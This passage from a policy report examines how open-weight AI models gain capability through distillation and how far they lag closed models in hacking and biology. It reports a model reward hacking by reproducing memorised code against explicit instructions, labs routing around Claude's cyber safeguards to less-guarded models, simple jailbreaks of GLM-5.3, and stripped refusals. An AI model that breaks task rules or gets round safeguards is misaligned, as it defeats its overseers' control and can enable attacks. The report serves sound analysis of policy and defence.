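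Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used far less data in *s1* (2025). They collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models, and picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on these raised its AIME score from 27% to 50%, or to 57% when the researchers also made it produce longer reasoning. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave 37%, and training on all 59,000 gave 53%, which is one more problem solved out of 30 than with the selected 1,000.

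The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP at the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumed earlier for an H100. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, had pre-trained the student on about 18 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 350,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model mathematics from scratch. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already been trained on a great deal of reasoning in pre-training, and that the examples taught it to use it.

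### Experiments in 2026

The newest experiments examine more closely how distillation depends on the student's existing abilities. *The Distillation Game* (2026) most closely resembles the copying of a closed model, because its teachers were the commercial models GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student scored 0.76% before training, 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55% after training with the teachers' traces. The traces helped much less on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the student scored 1% before training, 11% with answers alone and 12 to 16% with traces.

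The arithmetic result is less impressive than it looks, because Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scores about 78% on GSM8K. The student probably learned mostly the basics of setting out a solution, which ordinary post-training also teaches. On the harder problems, a student with three billion weights could make little use of even a very good explanation.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether better training could make up for a student model's small size. The teacher was a scaffold, a program that calls a model several times and combines the results. The teacher almost always improved with more calls, but a student with 1.7 billion weights showed no clear trend. That student still fell short of the teacher after the researchers changed the mix of training data, trained it for longer and adjusted more of its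 weights. A student with 4 billion weights outperformed the teacher.

If the same holds for larger models, a government could not turn a weak model into a frontier one by buying enough transcripts. It would need a student model close to the teacher in capability, and open-weight releases provide one.

Larger students may also lose little by seeing only the teacher's text and not its probabilities. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured how much students of different sizes gained from matching those probabilities. A student with 0.6 billion weights gained 4.3 percentage points on OlympiadBench, a set of very hard mathematics and science problems. One with 4 billion gained nothing, though it still failed more than half of the problems, and one with 8 billion lost a point. Programming scores showed a similar pattern: the smallest student gained 3.7 points and the largest gained 0.6.

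The variety of the examples matters too. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports training three students on about 200,000 tokens each. When those tokens came from about twelve passes over a small data set, all three got worse at answering questions, the largest most of all. With nine times as much independent data and the same amount of training, all three improved. This may help explain why companies collect millions of separate exchanges. Repetition is not always harmful, since the s1 model did well after five passes over its thousand examples.

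The student models in these 2026 experiments are all hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3. Most public evidence on distillation into models near the frontier comes from companies that accuse others of copying them.

### Reported campaigns

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in early 2025, when it alleged that DeepSeek had used its models' hidden reasoning to train DeepSeek-R1. According to Just Security, OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected outputs.

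Anthropic has published the most detail. It does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) accused seven, including the same three. The table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company.

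| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count; ran its own reselling service |
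| SenseTime | not named | no count; bought transcripts |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. The two totals cover different periods, so they don't give a growth rate. Not all of the exchanges became training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and returned Claude's answers as their own. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

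The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, reasoning and using software tools. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the reasoning traces it collected to help train three generations of its Qwen models. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that is typical, copying by distillation can start soon after a closed model is released.

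Zhipu's campaign before the release of its GLM-5.3 model is the most relevant to agreements on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's researchers wanted examples of hacking tasks and first tried Claude Fable, but gave up because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then turned to an older Claude model and another US company's best model, which they judged to be less well guarded. The safeguards made Claude Fable harder to copy but didn't stop the researchers from trying other models.

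Anthropic also says that its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It says a distilled model could help people reach dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. If so, filtering by topic would be a weak defence. Anthropic gives no figures with the claim, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was or how capable the student model was before distillation.

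Anthropic has an interest in these accusations because it competes with the companies it accuses, and cheap copies threaten its income. Its February post also used the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which the company already supported. Anthropic says it identified those responsible with high confidence, using network addresses, account details and information from other companies, but outsiders can't check most of this evidence. SCSP, a US think tank that favours a strong American lead in AI, calls the counts "provider-reported allegations" in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026).

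The accused companies have said little in public. Anthropic's September report includes no replies from them, and SCSP mentions a denial by Alibaba, but it concerns a separate allegation about the supply of chips. DeepSeek answered OpenAI's older accusation during peer review of its 2025 article in *Nature*, saying that DeepSeek-R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It accepted that its base model's training data probably included some AI-written text from the web. That answer doesn't cover the campaigns against Claude, which came later.

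### How closed developers defend themselves

Those who copy closed models mostly reach them through intermediaries that open accounts in bulk under false identities and resell access. Uren describes a large grey market that also serves students, academics and programmers. Some intermediaries record their customers' conversations and sell them to model developers, so some of the data for distillation comes from ordinary use. Uren doubts that the US government can shut the market down without banning access outright.

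Anthropic uses several defences against distillation together. Automated classifiers screen for requests that resemble data collection, and investigators try to trace groups of accounts to one organisation so they can ban all the accounts at once. Suspicious customers must prove their identity. Claude also shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full trace, and newer models are harder to trick into revealing the rest.

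In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data copiers collected by around 90 to 99%. The figure seems to refer mainly to reasoning traces, since Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Yang's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施* (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Anthropic's system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases and that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

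Even a cut of this size could leave copiers with plenty of data. If it applied evenly to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain. The upper figure is close to the February total for all three companies, which Anthropic called "industrial-scale", and the lower is nearly twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used for its distilled models. The remaining exchanges would be less useful if they contained only summaries, but student models in *The Distillation Game* still learned something from summarised traces.

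Anthropic can also count only the copying it detects. If some copiers have become better at hiding, the true reduction is smaller than the reported one. Others may have moved to a different closed model, as Zhipu did, which would improve Anthropic's figures while the copying continued.

### How much of the short lag distillation explains

Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid progress of the Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Wildeford adds in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the benefit compounds, because a company that distils today's models has a better starting point for developing the next ones. This matters more as AI takes over more of AI research.

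Others think these claims go too far. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) rejects the idea that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to US models. It argues that outputs from frontier models are an efficient way to get a student model started on reasoning, but are far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects agrees that distillation helps but doubts that it is crucial, pointing out that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report were too few to make a noticeable difference to a large model. That objection has been weaker since September, when Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks to DeepSeek.

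Interconnects' other objection, that distillation cannot replace large-scale reinforcement learning, still holds. The best models now depend on this training, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's. Generating those attempts accounts for most of the cost, so a company can use a teacher to get started but then has to use its own compute. Training on a teacher's outputs can also make a student worse, so a company needs skilled researchers to benefit from it.

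Benchmark scores can't settle the disagreement because, as SCSP warns, they cannot separate China's own progress from the gains of distillation. Reading from Epoch AI's chart, SCSP puts the gap between the best US and Chinese models on the ECI at about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 in November 2025. By the summer of 2026 the gap was 5 points, between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Anthropic was then recording its highest counts of copying, but Kimi K3 was also much larger than its predecessors and used a more efficient training method.

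*America First*, an essay on the AI race, argues that outputs from US models explain some of Kimi K3's ability, but that Moonshot's engineers are also very talented and nobody has a reliable way to divide the credit. The evidence fits this view best. Distillation probably shortens the lag for skills such as programming, where companies have collected the most data and the experiments show good transfer, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the reduction overall.

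How much open-weight developers rely on US models affects how well an agreement would work. If they rely on them heavily, a limit on the leading closed developers would slow them too, as *America First* points out. If they rely mostly on their own research, they would keep advancing and could catch up with the developers who had stopped. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that today's lag is a poor guide to what would happen if US companies slowed down. They think distillation deserves particular attention among the things Chinese developers get from the United States, which also include smuggled chips, because its effect is plausibly large and it is relatively easy to reduce.

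### What the lag after October 2026 could reveal

Anthropic's new defences offer a rough test of whether distillation explains much of open-weight models' short lag. If it does, and the defences work as well as Anthropic reports, the lag should now start to grow. If the lag stays the same, distillation was probably less important, or the copiers switched to distilling another model.

It is too early to tell whether the defences have had an effect. According to Raschka, the lag stood at 93 days on 3 December, well within its range over the past two years. The model that set it, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out only three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so Moonshot could have trained it on data from before the defences took effect. Models trained mostly on later data will probably not appear until 2027.

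Even then, one or two releases won't be enough, because the lag varies so much between releases that a real increase of a month could easily go unnoticed. Other changes will affect the lag at the same time. Chinese developers may get more chips, and closed developers may delay more releases.

The lag in each ability would be more informative than the overall lag. If copying was important, open-weight models should fall further behind in programming and tool use, which copiers targeted most heavily, than in abilities they mostly ignored. Analysts could also watch whether open-weight models approach the level of closed models that copiers can't access. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. If an open-weight model matched one of these before any comparable closed model went on general sale, that would be good evidence that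 its developer didn't need to distil a model that capable.

### Why bought outputs escape an inspector

An inspector who counts training compute measures the work done on a developer's own chips. With distillation, much of the valuable computation happens on the teacher's chips, usually in another country, where it looks like ordinary customer use. The student's developer receives transcripts, which are as easy to copy and hide as a file of weights. It may not even need an account with the teacher's owner, since Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors who had collected them from other people's conversations.

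The training that follows takes little compute. In the example above, fine-tuning a model the size of Kimi K2 on 400 billion tokens took 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Four hundred H100 chips could do this in about six days, and they would fit in four shipping containers, with a hundred chips in each. Even if Alibaba had used all 151 million exchanges, at 25,000 tokens each, to train a student of this size, the training would have taken about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The s1 experiment needed only about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

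Adding the teacher's computation, as the European Union's AI Act does, would still leave the total far below the threshold. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active weight, so a hypothetical teacher with 100 billion active weights would use 8 × 10²² FLOP to generate 400 billion tokens. A buyer also couldn't calculate the teacher's computation accurately, because closed developers rarely publish the size of their models.

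A compute limit still restricts distillers who want to match or pass the frontier, if Interconnects is right that the best models need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts. That training requires running many chips for a long time, and an inspector has some chance of noticing it. A developer content to stay somewhat behind the teacher can stop after fine-tuning. The best record of that kind of copying is in the customer logs of the teacher's developer, where Anthropic found its evidence, and an inspector at the student's data centre never sees those logs.

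## Tests of dangerous capability in open-weight models

Anyone can already download AI models with some of the capabilities that agreements on AI would restrict. In October 2026, researchers reported that an open-weight model had built working attacks on current versions of a major web browser for about $1,000 each. The best closed models can do considerably more, and most estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind them in hacking. Published tests are less informative about biological weapons, because they mostly measure whether a model will answer sensitive questions, not whether its answers would work in a laboratory.

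### The UK government's hacking tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, came out in July 2026. It covers two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai).

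The first part of the study consists of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking weak encryption or working out what software does without seeing its source code. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

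At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Both lags are shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The second part is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, across about 20 machines, to take over all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months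 older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

AISI gives the network result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, the lag could shrink quickly, because developers train models to carry out long tasks for ordinary commercial reasons, and the improvement would carry over to attacks.

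The open-weight models were much cheaper to use than the Opus models. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts on the network with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help a great deal with steps that a model completes occasionally, though not with steps it can never complete.

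AISI thinks its results slightly understate what the open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. It also warns against using the short lag as a forecast. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. The open-weight models in the study had only caught up with closed models from before those jumps.

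### Other estimates of the lag in hacking

Three other groups have used different tests to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. CAISI, a US agency, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a model four months older than GLM-5.2, but only as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. So open-weight models can lag less in a dangerous ability than they do overall.

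The research firm Lyptus Research applied METR's time-horizon method to 291 hacking tasks, with help from ten professional security experts. It estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The newest estimate, from October 2026, is for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI scored the model on a cyber version of its capabilities index and found it level with closed models from six to seven months earlier.

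| Test | Source | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 separate tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| 70 separate tasks | AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated company network | AISI | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Several cyber benchmarks combined | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Time horizon on 291 tasks | The Decoder, on Lyptus | open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Cyber version of the ECI | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

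The longer lag for GLM-5.3 could mean that closed models pulled further ahead with the jump in April, or it could come from the difference in tests. Nobody has yet run both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 through all of the tests.

The Lyptus results also depend heavily on how much computation a model may use. With two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% success rate on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With ten million, the figure rose to 10.5 hours, or about 1.8 doublings. Lyptus found that hacking horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the higher token limit was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is more than the whole lag of open-weight models. If open-weight models gain as much, a state could make up for an older model by running it for longer, and inspectors who monitor training would not notice. But a higher limit doesn't always help. GLM-5.2 stalled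 about a third of the way through AISI's network even with a limit of 100 million tokens.

### Open-weight models and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities, which makes it a useful comparison for open-weight models. It was the first model to take over The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

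About three and a half months later, an open-weight model, Kimi K3, also took over the network. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it succeeded in one attempt out of ten and reached step 17 on average. By then the best closed US models were reaching step 28.5 on average, with one succeeding in six attempts out of ten and another in seven.

Kimi K3 was further behind at developing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to carry out an attack. ExploitBench tests this with 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of V8 along with the fix, and earns points for each stage of an attack it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In CAISI's earlier run of the test, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The most serious stage lets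 an attacker run any program on the target machine. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the best closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at hacking because Moonshot AI trained it mostly on Claude's outputs about other subjects. This would fit the evidence that distillation works best for the skills that copiers collect examples of. But Anthropic says that distilled models can become better at hacking even from exchanges that contain little about it. Moonshot may instead have given hacking little attention in its own training.

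Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 by letting the model practise hacking in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Claude Fable 5's. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that exploiting flaws is a different skill, so the score alone doesn't show that GLM-5.3 could carry out an attack.

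*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by the Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), argues that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. As a competitor, Anthropic benefits from warnings about open-weight models. Zhipu also has reasons to encourage the comparison, since the reporters Baptista and Chen describe it as presenting GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted Mythos. The two companies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence of GLM-5.3's capabilities than it might seem.

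*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more independent check by the security-testing company Irregular, which tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring an attack in several stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen closed models begin to make similar progress in December 2025, with GPT-5.2.

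In some of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source programs. It used code remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. Remembering the original code makes the altered part easier to spot, so high scores on these tests may overstate how well the model would do on software it has never seen. Closed models also use remembered code, so the problem affects absolute scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

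Epoch AI's figures leave it unclear whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count the six to seven months back from late October and reach late March or April, around when Mythos Preview appeared. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before the jump. GLM-5.3 has probably come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but the results on multi-stage attacks don't show that it has matched Mythos Preview at taking over a network.

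### Attacks built from published security fixes

Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on real software. When developers of open-source programs fix a security flaw, they usually publish the corrected code before users receive the update. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the correction to find the flaw. In the past, few attackers could exploit this gap because doing so took a lot of time and expertise.

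*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used public security fixes to build a working exploit for each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The model used only information that was public when each version came out. Each exploit was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The researchers allowed the model up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

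The computing for each version cost about $1,000, excluding preparation. In total, the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment. The most recent attacks also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder.

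The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a better model might succeed. They mention early benchmark results suggesting that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, is stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

The Firefox result matters more than any benchmark score for an agreement that aims to deny states this ability, because a state could download GLM-5.3 and use it this way without training anything. The test required no secret knowledge of the target, but it did require $100,000 of preparation and people who knew how to set up the experiment. A government could afford that sum far more easily than an ordinary criminal could.

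### The closed frontier in December 2026

Closed models had moved well ahead by then. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network than The Last Ones. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted for the attacker to find, and it has stronger security controls and had been put through a security review by its designers, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

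Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers could not expect the same help.

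Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* allows a rough comparison with GLM-5.3 on the company's multi-stage scenarios. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once on only 3 of its 13 scenarios, so its average could not have been higher than 23%. On a separate test of finding new flaws in real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the top category.

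If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, counting from AISI's announcement, one of them will become able to take over a network like Zero Energy between April and July 2027. Until then, proof that a state has not trained such a model would be some evidence that it lacks this ability. The same proof is already much weaker evidence that a state cannot attack small, weakly defended networks, because it can download Kimi K3, which can sometimes carry out such attacks on its own.

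### Biology

Biological weapons are harder to test for, because testers can't let a novice try to make one with a model's help. They rely instead on questions and written tasks. When CAISI gave models a private set of sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did. Other Chinese models answered even more. This test measures only whether a model responds and how much detail it gives, not whether its answers are correct.

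Tests of general science suggest that GLM-5.2 has much of the background knowledge needed to make a weapon. It scored 91% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, against 93% for Mythos Preview, and 75% on harder problems at the level of international science olympiads, against 83%. These gaps are much smaller than those in hacking. But the questions cover published science, and someone trying to make a weapon would also need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill.

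The safety organisation SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks and on hacking tasks, and it refused none of them. This is the more relevant result for an agreement because it covers what the model can do as well as what it will discuss. But it doesn't show how much more a group planning an attack would gain from the model than from textbooks and a search engine.

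The lag in hacking is also a poor guide to the lag in biology. AISI says its cyber results support no conclusions about other abilities. Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve their models' programming, which helps with hacking, and fewer reasons to train them in the practical details of handling dangerous pathogens. They may also remove such material from the training data.

### Loss of control

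Some proposed agreements aim to prevent AI systems from acting against the wishes of the people who run them. Irregular's work on GLM-5.3 gives limited evidence about such behavior. In one set of tests, the researchers explicitly told the model not to write out code it remembered from training, but it repeatedly wrote out such code word for word and used it to reach correct answers.

Irregular interprets this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by breaking one of the task's intended rules. Ignoring a rule about remembered code is much less serious than evading human control, but it is more worrying in a model that can also carry out multi-stage attacks. Irregular advises organisations to test how well such models follow restrictions before giving them more freedom. Each user of a downloaded model has to do that testing.

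Developers may be able to improve a model's behaviour before they release its weights. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer written for policymakers, describes research on what models learn about AI from their training text. When the researchers added more documents about AI systems behaving well, misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pre-training gave most of the benefit. Part of the effect survived ordinary post-training, which is encouraging, but deliberately training the model to behave badly would be a harder test.

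### How long safeguards last

Developers of open-weight models add safeguards. Zhipu told Baptista and Chen that GLM-5.3 had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that the company had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect only Zhipu's own service, and anyone who has the weights can undo the training. Versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed are already available for download.

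The refusals were easy to avoid even in unaltered models. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused on ten exploit-development tasks that stated no such purpose. Developers can't easily prevent this, because the same request can come from a criminal or from an engineer testing a company's defences. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Ament and colleagues presented their work as a security exercise and met no refusals, even on Zhipu's own service.

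Closed models can fail in similar ways. The Next Web reports that the research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of general methods for getting past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Google and xAI can block such methods on their own services once they learn of them, which Zhipu cannot do for downloaded copies.

A more lasting approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *The Open-Weight Problem* summarises the Deep Ignorance project, which trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which the researchers had removed material relevant to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. The models did little better than chance on tests of that knowledge, and their general abilities were unharmed. When the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 300 million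 tokens of the missing kind of material, the models still did much worse than an unfiltered one.

This is the best evidence that safeguards can survive publication, but the attempt to undo them was modest. By the usual formula, training 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

which a single H100 chip could do in about nine hours. A state laboratory could easily do hundreds of times as much and could supply material that no public data set contains. Filtering may therefore protect much better against individuals and small groups than against governments.

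The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the request or gave them a search tool. The researchers combined filtering with other defences, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The experiments used models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and Kimi K3 might work out more of the missing knowledge from related science.

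Filtering training data looks less promising for preventing hacking. Fixing software requires knowing how programs fail, so a developer who removed that knowledge from a model would lose customers. Filtering also can't help with models that are already public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies 16 unsolved problems, from training data to monitoring models after release, and finds that researchers have done little work on safety tools specific to open-weight models.

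### Defensive uses

The abilities that help an attacker break into a system also help its owner find the weak points first. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Zhipu argues that smaller security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source programs should have such tools too, without depending on a few closed developers to select them for access.

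Open-weight models are already helping defenders. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most downloadable models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. The networking company Cisco has released open-weight models called Antares that search code for flaws. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment also found an unknown flaw that Mozilla could fix.

Open weights have practical advantages for defenders. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines, without sending confidential code or records of an attack to another company, and can keep the model unchanged for as long as it wants. Open-weight models are also less likely to refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of SaferAI's hacking tasks that the testers could not complete the benchmark, and such refusals could also stop a defender from reproducing an attack to understand it.

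The disagreement is over whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can help stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their methods within a week, while defenders such as hospitals take longer. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos on this point. GLM-5.3 built its attacks in under two days, while Firefox and Chrome release updates weekly, and many organisations take far longer to update their software. Ament and colleagues recommend more frequent browser updates and keeping fixes private until they are ready to install.

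### From test results to real harm

A damaging attack would require several steps beyond a successful test. The Last Ones has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model begins with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it to and provides the initial access. The Firefox attack works only if the attacker gets people to visit a particular web page, and a thief would then have to make money from the stolen files.

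Tests of a single skill could also understate the danger. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe describes a criminal economy around hacking that includes people who sell access to networks, handle payments and trade in attack tools. He argues that no single task holds most of this economy back, but that criminals could gain a lot from a private model that helped with many tasks at once. A benchmark that measures only exploit development would miss most of that gain.

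The months since GLM-5.3 came out provide some evidence of actual harm, but it is hard to interpret. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that little had changed even though anyone could download a model about as capable as Mythos Preview. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had become public in April.

A flood of reports of critical software flaws followed, which some people called Black October, along with a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the earlier argument but is more nervous about it, and accepts that "fine" is too mild a word for a period of expensive and disruptive repairs. Lambert had expected public infrastructure to keep working, and so far most of the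 damage has been to companies that run large digital services.

A surge in reported flaws can reflect better defence rather than more harm, because defenders report the flaws they find so that developers can fix them. The count also doesn't separate open-weight models from closed ones, which both defenders and attackers were using over the same months. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

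Better evidence would link particular attacks to particular models, but such links are hard to establish for open-weight models. When someone misuses a closed model, its developer may have a record of the requests. An attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no such record with anyone else, so investigators may never learn whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

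## Models of how capability spreads, and the case for verifying only the frontier

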